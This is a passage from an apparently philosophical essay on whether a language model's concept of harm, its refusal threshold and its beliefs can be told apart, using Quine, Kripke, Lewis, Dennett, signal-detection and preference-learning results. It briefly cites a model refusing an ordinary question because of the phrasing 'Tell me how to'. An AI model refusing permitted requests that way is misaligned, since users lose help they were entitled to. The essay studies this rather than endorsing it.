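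Suppose the retrained model gives lock-picking instructions and labels them not harmful. On one interpretation, it has stopped believing that the instructions hurt anybody, while its desires and its use of the word "harmful" are unchanged. On another, it still believes that they lead to an occasional burglary, but its desire to avoid small harms is weaker and it now uses "harmful" only for serious ones. The first interpretation resembles Story B, and the second resembles Story A with a change in how the model uses the word.

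Further questions would help us choose between the interpretations. If the model's estimate of the number of burglaries hasn't changed, for example, the second looks better. A defender of the first could also reinterpret "burglary", then "theft" and "stolen", but each step makes the model harder to understand, which charitable interpretation is meant to avoid.

Davidson did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison fits Story B and Story C, in which all the cut-offs rise, because a simple conversion turns one into the other. It fits Story A and Story B less well, because no such conversion turns a model that flags lock-picking tutorials on a school's website into one that lets them through.

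### Quine's translators

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, since whenever one is present so is the other. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the answer wouldn't help, because the local word for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

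This kind of indeterminacy does not affect which requests a harm concept covers. We could translate a model's word as "harmful request" or as "request with a harmful part", and the word would apply to the same requests either way.

Quine's other argument is that two translators might agree about everything the speakers say about their immediate surroundings and still credit them with different theories of the world, because each translator can make up for a difference in one sentence by adjusting others. One translator might credit a model with the view that lock-picking tutorials do harm but that withholding them does more. Another might translate its word "harmful" as "harmful on balance" and credit it with the view that the tutorials do some damage but are not harmful on balance.

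Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory of anything, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that a theory of nature, once accepted, settles the facts about trees but still doesn't settle which translation is correct. He held that any facts about translation would have to be physical facts, and so concluded that there are no facts about translation.

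The reply depends on which physical facts are relevant to translation. Quine counted only people's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences in observable circumstances, because he thought there was nothing more to linguistic meaning. For a network, we can also record every weight and activation. Quine's argument doesn't show that more than one translation would still fit once these are included, so anyone who applies his conclusion to a network must either show this or defend counting only behaviour.

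### From "quus" to "quarm"

Kripke's argument, which he drew from Wittgenstein and published in 1982, has no such restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), his imaginary sceptic lets us use every fact about a person's mind and behaviour. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

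x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit both functions. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false.

We can build a similar case for harm. Suppose no request in a model's training data involved a brain implant. Call a request *quarmful* if it is harmful and doesn't involve a brain implant. Every label in the training data fits both concepts. A user then asks how to switch off a stranger's implant, and the model explains how. The model may have the concept of harm and have made a mistake, or it may have applied the concept of quarm correctly.

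Giving the model a definition, such as "harmful means likely to hurt someone", only moves the problem to the word "hurt", whose meaning could also include an exception for implants. The more promising reply is that the model had a disposition to respond to the implant request in a particular way before anyone sent it. We can discover that disposition by running the model, and identify the concept from the result.

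The first of Kripke's two main objections to this reply is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those. Likewise, quarm could differ from harm only for requests too long for the model to read. That difference matters little to a developer, who only needs to know about requests the model can receive.

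The objection about mistakes is more serious. People are disposed to get some sums wrong, and if their dispositions determined what they meant, those answers would be correct. The words "Tell me how to" made OpenAI's o3 refuse a question it otherwise answered. If its dispositions determined what its harm concept applies to, we might have to say that those four words made the question harmful. We want to say that the wording misled the model, but that requires a standard other than the model's dispositions.

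*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. In its experiments, models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Several of the six remedies it examines extended the range, but none removed the collapse. This makes quus seem less fanciful, but it doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, since the collapse is itself a fact about the models. The sceptic argues that even a model that passed every test would fit some rule that differs from addition on untested cases.

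### Ideal conditions and shared practice

One way to exclude mistakes is to consider only how the model would respond in ideal conditions, with no misleading wording and unlimited time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* raises the objection that a real person has no dispositions, known or unknown, that extend to such conditions. Similarly, a network with a much larger memory would be a different network. Developers could build it in many ways, and the resulting networks might classify different requests as harmful.

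We also can't easily say which conditions are ideal without already knowing which concept the model has. Suppose the model calls lock-picking instructions harmful after reasoning about burglars, and harmless after reasoning about people locked out of their homes. Whichever condition we call ideal, we have already chosen between a wider and a narrower concept of harm. We could require the model to consider both groups, but its verdict might depend on which it considered last. The appeal to ideal conditions works well for clear mistakes, such as those caused by the phrase "Tell me how to", but badly for borderline requests.

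The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf is that an answer counts as correct if the community would not correct it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this view to language models, holding that only a shared practice, and nothing about a system on its own, can settle which continuation is correct. On this view, quarm is the wrong standard because people would correct anyone who called it harmless to disable a stranger's implant.

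Shared practice gives a model's word "harmful" its public meaning, so a model that calls a harmful request harmless has made a mistake. But careful judges disagree about borderline requests, so practice may not settle whether lock-picking instructions are harmful. Barman and colleagues add that shared practice also doesn't reveal what inside a system produces its answers. Two versions of a model could be held to the same public standard and still sort requests quite differently.

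### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six constraints on an acceptable interpretation. Three of them bear most directly on the lock-picking model:

- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place, allowing for his evidence and training.
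- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he should generally try to say only what he believes.

The extra training rewarded the model for helping with borderline requests. If it supplied no new evidence about burglars, the principle of charity counts against a change of belief. Lewis allows that training can change someone's basic values, as when a person learns to like raw eel, so a change of desire is easier to justify, which favours Story A. But if the model's answers now describe lock-picking instructions as harmless, the principle of truthfulness favours Story B.

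Lewis accepts that there may be no single answer when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly and several compromises are equally good. He mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He does not accept that two quite different interpretations could both be perfect. He writes that if someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, they would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints. He labels this a "Credo", and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. It also gives little reassurance about language models, because their inconsistent behaviour makes compromises likely.

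*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) bears on how to compare a retrained model with its predecessor. Lewis considers a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state normally means that register 17 contains a particular number. In one defective calculator, the state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis says that it still means the same thing, because we interpret it by its role in calculators of that kind.

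In Story C, lock-picking still scores 5, but the model no longer calls it harmful. If the model belongs to the same kind as the original, a score of 5 may still mean "harmful", in which case the model fails to act on it. If the model is the first of a new kind, a score of 5 means "not harmful". Lewis concedes that it can be unclear which kind is relevant, and that this is a further source of indeterminacy.

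Lewis later added that, among interpretations that otherwise fit, the correct one assigns the most natural meanings. Green things, for example, resemble one another in a way that things which are green until some date and blue afterwards do not. This is a good reply to the sceptic about quarm, because quarm makes an arbitrary exception for implants. It helps less with choices like the one in the lock-picking case, between "harmful" and "seriously harmful", which seem about equally natural.

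### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett takes a middle position. We can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance, and it works well for a chess computer. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can usefully predict its behaviour this way. He thinks the patterns that make these predictions succeed are real, but that two sets of beliefs and desires may predict the same pattern equally well. In that case, he thinks there need not be a deeper fact about which set is correct.

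A tie between two stories should count as evidence that there is no fact of the matter only if they predict all the behaviour we could observe equally well. Stories A and B predict refusals equally well, but they can be told apart by what they predict the model will flag. Stories B and C are tied on all observable behaviour.

Although Stories B and C are tied, there is still something to discover. An engineer can describe the model's design instead of its beliefs, and in that description either the activations that carry the scores have changed or the cut-offs have. Dennett can accept that this is a real difference in how the two networks work and still deny that it makes one story about the model's beliefs the true one.

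### Interpreting a network with its states on record

Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out, so he said that his problem was not a real-life task. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the problem is much closer to a real-life task for AI systems. Nobody has full knowledge of a person's brain states, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of a network's computations and can test what it would do in other conditions. Chalmers proposes that they try to build a "thought logger", a system that lists another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In Story A, the log might record a judgement that lock-picking instructions are harmful, along with a stronger goal of helping. In Story B, it would record a judgement that they are harmless.

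To write such a log, researchers need a theory of which internal states count as which attitudes. Chalmers divides the main principles into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what it affects). Principles based on information work less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and presumably harm, while theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies". Many theories now combine the two.

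The combination works well in simple cases. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations that represented a square, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. A quus-like alternative to "black piece here" is still possible, but it would explain no more than the simple description does.

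Harm is a harder case because borderline requests have no agreed answers, so a probe trained on them may learn only how the labellers classified them. Chalmers adds that probes suit states like belief and don't obviously extend to goals. The change in Story A is a change in goals.

Davidson's problem remains when the evidence includes a network's activations, because experiments that alter a network also need interpretation. In one that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We could say that the model acquired a false belief that it fails to use in some contexts, or that the edit changed only what it tends to write after certain words.

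The extra evidence removes much of the support for Quine's conclusion, because a description now has to fit the network's internal workings as well as its answers. It can't refute Kripke's sceptic, who already allowed us every fact. If we found no component in the network that checks for brain implants, the sceptic could still say that the model has the concept of quarm and that its computations misapply it. Kripke makes a similar point about adding machines. Real machines break down, and we can't say which of their outputs are errors unless we already know which function they are supposed to compute.

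But a developer comparing two versions of a model can ask whether the sorting has changed without deciding which sorting is correct. Suppose the score for lock-picking falls from 5 to 3 during training. The sceptic can say that the model has followed one strange rule throughout, under which lock-picking gets a lower score after the update. The model has then kept its concept, whereas on the ordinary description its concept has narrowed. Under either description, the score has fallen and the school's filter now lets the tutorials through.

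## Why refusals alone cannot tell a moved boundary from a moved threshold

Even if there is a fact about whether the lock-picking model's harm scores fell or its refusal threshold rose, a developer who has only the model's refusals can't discover it. The same ambiguity arises for any scores and any threshold, not just the numbers in Stories A and B. Refusals can sometimes show that both stories are false, but only if we make assumptions about how the model decides.

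### The proof

Let h(x) be the harm score of request x, and let t be the refusal threshold. The model refuses x when h(x) > t.

If g is any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, then g(h(x)) > g(t) exactly when h(x) > t. Replacing every score h(x) with g(h(x)) and the threshold t with g(t) therefore produces the same refusals.

Applying g(y) = y − 2 to Story A lowers every score by 2 and the threshold from 6 to 4, which gives Story B. Other functions, such as g(y) = y³, also leave the refusals unchanged. Lock-picking then scores 125 and the threshold is 216, so we can't infer from refusals how far apart the scores are either.

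A developer could learn something about the order of the scores by using system prompts that set different thresholds. If the model stops refusing to explain lock-picking before it stops refusing to plan a burglary as the threshold rises, the burglary plan has the higher score. The scores themselves would remain unknown, because applying g to every score and every threshold would leave the refusals unchanged.

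Collecting more refusals doesn't help. This follows from a general result in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026). Suppose a procedure reads a record of refusals, however long, and outputs "Story A" or "Story B". Since both stories produce the same records, the procedure outputs "Story A" with the same probability, q, whichever is true. It is right with probability q if Story A is true and 1 − q if Story B is true, and these can't both exceed ½. The result applies only to passive observation. Reliable declarations, interventions, or good reasons to exclude some possibilities can all help distinguish the two stories.

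Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the explanation will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies the similar problem of inferring goals from behaviour, and notes that ambiguity is harmless if every explanation that fits the data gives the same result in practice. A developer can forecast refusals with either explanation, but a school that wants to screen web pages with the same harm scores needs to know whether the boundary or the threshold moved.

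### Refusals that vary from one occasion to the next

A common way to describe a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it is

P(refuse x) = σ(a(h(x) − t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The positive number a determines how sharply the probability rises as the score passes the threshold. If a is very large, the model almost always refuses when the score is above the threshold and almost never when it is below.

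Researchers can ask the model the same thing many times and estimate the log-odds of a refusal:

L(x) = ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(h(x) − t)

But they can't separate a, h and t. If we multiply all the scores and the threshold by a positive number k, add m to each, and divide a by k, the log-odds stay the same:

(a/k)[(k·h(x) + m) − (k·t + m)] = a(h(x) − t)

Researchers can therefore estimate a(h(x) − t) for each request and a(h(x) − h(y)) for each pair. They can also estimate ratios of differences, such as [h(x) − h(y)]/[h(y) − h(z)], because a and t cancel out. For example, they could learn that the gap between a burglary plan and lock-picking is as large as the gap between lock-picking and a question about how locks work, but not how large either gap is.

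With a = 1, the refusal rates in the two stories are as follows.

| Request | Score before | Refusal rate before | Rate after, Story A | Rate after, Story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a burglary of a particular house | 8 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Explain how to pick a lock | 5 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Explain how the pins in a lock work | 2 | 12% | 2% | 2% |

Two reference requests can fix the scale only if training leaves their scores unchanged. In Story B, training lowered those scores along with the rest. Suppose a developer set a bread recipe to 0 and nerve-agent instructions to 10 both before and after training, then inferred everything else from the refusal rates. For the model in Story B, the developer would wrongly conclude that the threshold had risen to 6, as in Story A.

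*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the ambiguity of a data source by the changes in an agent's goals that leave the data the same. By a similar measure, refusal rates are less ambiguous than all-or-nothing refusals, because fewer changes in the scores and threshold leave the rates the same. But this extra information depends on σ describing the model's variability correctly. If σ could be any increasing function, we could recover only the order of the scores from the rates.

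A similar result holds for agents that are still learning to pursue their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we assume is that such an agent's mistakes become negligible on average, we can generally learn only which action it prefers in each situation. We can learn more if the agent is Boltzmann rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. When the only actions are refusing and helping, this rule gives the formula with σ.

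Borderline requests are the most informative here. If a model refuses none of 100 attempts at a request, its refusal rate is probably below 3%, so L is below about −3.5, but we can't tell whether it is −4 or −40.

### What refusals can rule out

Suppose training changes only the refusal threshold, raising it from t to t′. Any request the model now refuses has h(x) > t′ > t, so the model also refused it before. The new set of refused requests therefore lies within the old one. If the threshold falls instead, the old set lies within the new one.

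Now suppose the retrained model explains lock-picking, which it used to refuse to do, but refuses to invent a cruel nickname for a classmate, which it used to do. Moving a single threshold can't explain this, because it can add refusals or remove them, but not both. A uniform fall in the scores can't explain it either, because it would produce the same refusals as a higher threshold. This rules out both Story A and Story B, so either the scores have changed order or the model doesn't decide by comparing a harm score with a single threshold.

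Nested sets are much weaker evidence. If training lowered only the score for lock-picking, the model would refuse fewer requests and no new ones, as it would if its threshold had risen slightly.

Random variation can also make the sets look as if they cross. In Story A, with a = 1, the model refuses to explain lock-picking 73% of the time before training and 27% afterwards. If researchers ask once before and once after, the model has a 7% chance (0.27 × 0.27) of helping the first time and refusing the second. Among 300 requests like this one, about 22 would look like new refusals. Asking each question many times solves this.

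A change in a can raise some refusal rates and lower others, even when the scores and threshold stay the same. With the threshold at 4, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the refusal rate for a request that scores 5 from 73% to 88%, and reduces it for one that scores 3 from 27% to 12%. Comparing the order of the refusal rates is therefore safer. With a single threshold, a higher score always means a higher refusal rate, whatever the values of a and t. If the model used to refuse one request more often than another and now refuses it less often, the scores have changed order or the single-threshold rule is wrong.

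### Four requests and three explanations

The single-threshold rule could easily be wrong. With an allowance for the user's benefit, u(x), as in the rule given earlier, a model refuses when

h(x) − λu(x) > t

where λ is the weight it gives to the benefit. Suppose that λ was originally 0 and t was 4. Training raises λ to 1, so that the model takes users' interests into account, and lowers t to 2.

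| Request | Harm h | Benefit u | Refuses before (h > 4) | h − u | Refuses after (h − u > 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a burglary of a particular house | 8 | 1 | yes | 7 | yes |
| Explain how to pick a lock | 5 | 4 | yes | 1 | no |
| Invent a cruel nickname for a classmate | 3 | 0 | no | 3 | yes |
| Explain how the pins in a lock work | 2 | 4 | no | −2 | no |

The model has stopped refusing one request and started refusing another without any change in its harm scores. It now refuses to invent the nickname, even though that request's score of 3 is below its boundary for harmful requests.

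Separate thresholds for different topics would produce the same refusals. If the threshold for locks and burglary rises from 4 to 6 and the threshold for insults falls from 4 to 2, the model now explains lock-picking and refuses the nickname. It still refuses the burglary plan and still explains the pins.

A change in the harm scores would also fit. Suppose the model always uses a threshold of 4, and training changes the four scores to 9, 3, 5 and 0, each the old value of h − u plus 2. Any rule that weighs benefit against harm has an equivalent like this, because we can subtract λu(x) from each harm score and call the result the new harm score.

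Researchers can still use a weaker form of the nested-sets test if they can limit what besides harm affects refusals. If each topic has its own threshold, the refusals within each topic should be nested. If benefit matters, requests that offer the same benefit should keep their order. But researchers then need to decide what counts as a topic, because the test would rule nothing out if every request could be its own topic. For benefit, they need a measure that doesn't rely on the refusals.

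### An illusion that looks like a change of response

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether something changes what people perceive or only what they say. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show that, contrary to a common assumption, a change in perception can alter the criterion, c, without affecting sensitivity, d′. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards.

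They simulated ten observers, who each judged 1,000 lines as "long" or "short". The lines were 5 or 7 cm long, and the observers answered "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. Perceived lengths varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails shifted the average perceived length by 13% in one direction or the other. The researchers had built the illusion into perception and kept the cut-off fixed, yet the illusion affected c and not d′. When they simulated a change in the cut-off instead, c and d′ were both similar to their values under the illusion.

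In a simplified version of the calculation, an observer who sees lines without tails answers "long" for about 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones. Suppose outward tails add 0.8 cm to the perceived length of every line. With the cut-off still at 6 cm, the observer now answers "long" for 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones. An observer who is immune to the illusion but lowers the cut-off to 5.2 cm gives exactly the same percentages.

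For the same reason, a higher c with an unchanged d′ doesn't establish Story A. Witt and colleagues found that researchers had made the corresponding mistake about several illusions. In one, two objects that move through each other seem to bounce if a sound plays when they meet. The sound changed c but not d′, and the researchers concluded that it affected people's decisions.

The argument applies only when both curves shift. If people are listening for a faint tone that is sometimes absent, a bias in how they hear the tone affects only the trials that contain it, so it changes d′ and, by the earlier formula for c, changes c by half as much. If training lowered the scores of harmful requests and left those of harmless requests unchanged, d′ would likewise fall. But d′ could also fall because the scores had become noisier, and training may also change the scores of harmless requests.

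### Goals and ways of choosing

A more general result allows any rule for turning scores into refusals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain an agent's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns what it wants into actions. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

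The same reasoning applies to harm scores. Whatever scores we assign to requests, we can explain all the model's refusals by supposing that it ignores the scores and refuses whatever is on a suitably chosen list. The nested-sets test could exclude Stories A and B only because we had assumed a particular kind of rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify what an agent wants, because some absurd explanations are very simple. An agent might want nothing and just behave as it does. It might want only to behave as it does, and always do what it most wants. Or it might want the opposite, and always do what it least wants. Each explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. We can also reverse any sensible explanation. A model that wants to prevent harm and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like a model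 that wants to cause harm and is equally bad at it, and the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify each person's biases in detail. Their argument for this is weaker. A sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be no shorter, since they contain a description of the same behaviour. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is so close in length to the sensible one that a different programming language could make it shorter.

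### Adding assumptions or data

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. The earlier *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) states such assumptions as an explicit model of false beliefs and biases, then infers those beliefs and biases together with preferences. Even with such a model, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences.

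Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the agent is close to optimal or that researchers already know what it wants in some tasks. They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, and measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

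Knowing the goals in some tasks led to 90% of the maximum reward on average, starting from a near-optimal planner led to about 86%, and assuming that the agents were optimal led to 67%. Learning goals and planning together without the near-optimal starting point led to only 3%. Yet this last version, which got the goals almost entirely wrong, predicted the actions of optimal agents in new grids more accurately (72%) than the version with the near-optimal starting point (64%).

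For the lock-picking model, the corresponding assumptions would be that it uses one threshold for similar requests, that it mostly refuses what it classifies as harmful, or that researchers already know some of its harm scores. Any of these could be wrong. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that every method for learning goals relies on assumptions about psychology that are unlikely to be exactly right, so we need to know how much damage a given error does.

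Experiments can also replace some of the guesswork. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Researchers vary the probability of each value of the variable and observe when the agent switches treatments. If they know how much the agent values a cure, they can infer its estimates of the treatments' effects from the switching point.

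Similarly, suppose researchers tell the model what share of the people asking how to pick a lock are burglars, and it starts refusing when the share exceeds 16%. With the earlier weights of 50 for a burglary and 4 for the benefit of helping, it must think that the instructions give each burglar a 50% chance of committing an extra burglary, since 0.16 × 0.5 × 50 = 4. If the switching point rises to 32% after training and the weights are the same, the estimated chance has fallen to 25%. But if the weight of a burglary has fallen to 25, the estimate hasn't changed, so the experiment separates belief from desire only if we already know one of them.

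Looking inside the agent doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. *Learning human preferences* points out that we could have a complete diagram of an agent's parts and still not know which to label "beliefs" and which "preferences". We would need an assumption about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs in response to observations. Likewise, an engineer who found a number in the network that fell from 5 to 3 would need a reason to call it a harm score rather than a measure of reluctance.

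In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases allow an algorithm to make sense of everything people have written about them. In his pessimistic scenario, this fails because the brain reuses the same machinery for both, which leaves them too entangled to separate. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both but the biases differ, the discrepancies should help to identify the biases. Researchers could similarly compare a model's refusals with its judgements of another model's answers. If the model now explains lock-picking but still criticises another model for doing so, a higher refusal threshold becomes a more likely explanation, provided that both responses depend on the same harm score.

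## Whether judging something harmful already includes being moved against it

Comparing what a model refuses with what it criticises in other models makes sense only if a model can judge something harmful without being inclined to refuse it. An argument based on a long dispute in moral philosophy implies that the two can't come completely apart:

1. To judge an act harmful is to evaluate it negatively.
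2. Anyone who evaluates an act negatively necessarily has some motivation not to do it.
3. In a model that someone asks to help with the act, this motivation would be a tendency to decline.
4. So a model with no tendency to decline does not judge the act harmful.

Even if the argument is sound, Story A could still be true, because the motivation can be slight and other motives can outweigh it. In Story A, the model explains lock-picking even though the harm score still pushes it towards refusing. A system prompt that lowered the threshold by 2 would make it refuse again.

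In a more extreme case, developers train away all of a model's refusals, so its harm scores no longer affect whether it helps. The model still calls lock-picking instructions harmful when asked, and it still flags lock-picking tutorials when a school asks it to. The argument implies that this model doesn't judge anything harmful.

The third premise is too narrow. A model that is motivated against an act might still help while adding a warning or leaving out a dangerous step, as GPT-5's training encourages. So we have to suppose that the indifferent model helps fully and shows no reluctance.

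### Harm as being worse off

The first premise conflicts with counterfactual accounts of harm, which are the most common in philosophy according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). In the standard version in Carlson (2018), an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Suppose a burglar takes goods worth £900 and the householder's insurance pays £700. If nothing else changes, she is £200 worse off than she would have been, so the burglary harmed her. An insurance assessor can work this out without caring about her, and a burglar with a grudge can work it out beforehand and choose her house because the burglary would harm her.

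Evaluating how someone's life goes is different from being against what makes it go worse. The burglar with a grudge agrees that the burglary is bad for the householder, and is keener to commit it for that reason. So even if "better off" is an evaluative term, because it depends on what makes a life go well, the second premise is much less plausible when applied to this kind of evaluation.

However, counterfactual accounts may be wrong. A woman would be better off if her friend gave her a set of golf clubs, but he doesn't harm her by keeping them. A doctor who withholds a patient's medicine does seem to harm the patient. If the difference is that the doctor owed the patient the medicine, then some judgements of harm depend on judgements about what people ought to do, which makes the first premise more plausible. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. *A causal analysis of harm*, which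 offers a formal definition based on causation, quotes Ben Bradley calling the existing attempts "a mess".

A developer doesn't need to settle whether judging something harmful includes being moved against it. If a model's harm score only estimates how much worse off people will be, the argument doesn't apply to it, whatever "harmful" means in ordinary speech.

### The amoralist

The second premise is a version of motivational internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines this as the view that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated to some degree to abide by it. Externalists think moral judgements usually motivate people but don't have to.

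Michael Smith argues for internalism by observing that people's motivation changes when their moral judgements do. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic, until Thomson convinces her that it is permissible. We expect Jones to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Smith thinks an externalist has to say that Jones wants to do whatever is right, and that her view of what is right has changed. He calls that desire "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love.

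Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that a good person can have both kinds of motive. Smith's complaint is even weaker against an externalist account of language models. Training on refusals could easily give a model a general tendency to decline whatever it classifies as harmful, even if that motive is not admirable.

Externalists also appeal to the amoralist, who sincerely judges that some acts are wrong but is completely unmoved. The indifferent model looks like an artificial example. David Brink, who made the amoralist central to his case for externalism, holds that whether moral judgements motivate people is a contingent fact about psychology. If sympathy is a deep feature of human nature, as Hume thought, most people's judgements will move them reliably, but someone without sympathy could make the same judgements and not care.

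One internalist reply, from R. M. Hare, is that people like the amoralist use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. This reading suits language models, because pretraining teaches them what people call harmful. To test it, researchers could ask the indifferent model for most people's verdict on a request and then for its own. If its own verdicts regularly differed from the majority's, came with relevant reasons, and matched how it flagged web pages, it could not just be using "harmful" to mean what most people call harmful. Its verdicts might still be predictions of what experts would say.

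Ordinary intuitions give this reply some support. A study that Jesse Prinz cites asked people about two marijuana smokers. One says smoking marijuana is wrong, but feels no guilt and has nothing against other smokers. The other says it isn't wrong, but feels guilty and disapproves of other smokers. Most respondents thought that only the second smoker really believed it was wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this shows at most what ordinary people think moral judgement is.

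Smith's own version of internalism requires motivation only in people who are practically rational, and James Dreier's only in people who are psychologically normal. These versions allow for someone who is too depressed to care, but they no longer support the conclusion about models. The indifferent model's lack of any tendency to decline could mean that it doesn't judge lock-picking harmful, or that it does but isn't rational or normal. To apply Dreier's version, we would also have to decide whether a normal model is one that resembles people or other models.

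A further case is harder to dismiss as insincere or irrational. An aid worker has helped the sick and poor for 20 years because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and loses the motivation, but she still thinks she ought to help. Some internalists therefore require only that a moral judgement be suitably connected to judgements that do come with motivation, such as the aid worker's own earlier ones. By this standard the indifferent model could still judge things harmful, because it used to refuse them. John Tresan considers a version in which the connected judgements can be those of the believer's community. Even a website filter that had never refused anything might then count as judging things harmful, if its community includes the people whose writing it learned from.

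### Patients who judge well and act badly

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argues that there are real amoralists, people who make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Her examples are people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps connect thought with emotion. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning and answer moral questions as other people do, but often fail to act accordingly. Their skin conductance also doesn't change in the usual way when they encounter emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack motivation.

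Michael Cholbi accepts that patients with ventromedial frontal damage understand moral concepts and reason normally, but doubts that they have moral beliefs. They might reason only from suppositions, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them". In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that nobody could answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" from that conditional alone. The patients answer such questions the way other people do, so they must also accept that enslaving people is wrong. If Cholbi calls this a supposition rather than a belief just because it doesn't motivate them, he assumes the internalism he set out to defend.

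Roskies thinks people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts and events but keep old ones. This would explain why damage in early childhood prevents people from learning moral concepts, while damage in adulthood leaves them intact.

If this is right, the indifferent model resembles someone injured as an adult, since it learned to refuse before it lost its refusals. A filter that never learned to refuse is more like someone injured in childhood. That comparison may not hold, because in OLMo-3 moral content had nearly settled before most of the refusal mechanism existed. On this view people need feelings to learn moral content, but models may be able to learn it without a tendency to refuse.

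The evidence from patients has two weaknesses. First, a missing skin response is an indirect sign of missing motivation, and people injured as adults are generally not violent, perhaps because their judgements still restrain them or because they have kept old habits. Second, their judgements aren't entirely normal. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) describes earlier research in which such patients were more willing than others to endorse pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. On problems of this kind, the injury seems to have changed what patients judge permissible as well as weakened their motivation to act on those judgements.

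### What people with psychopathy judge

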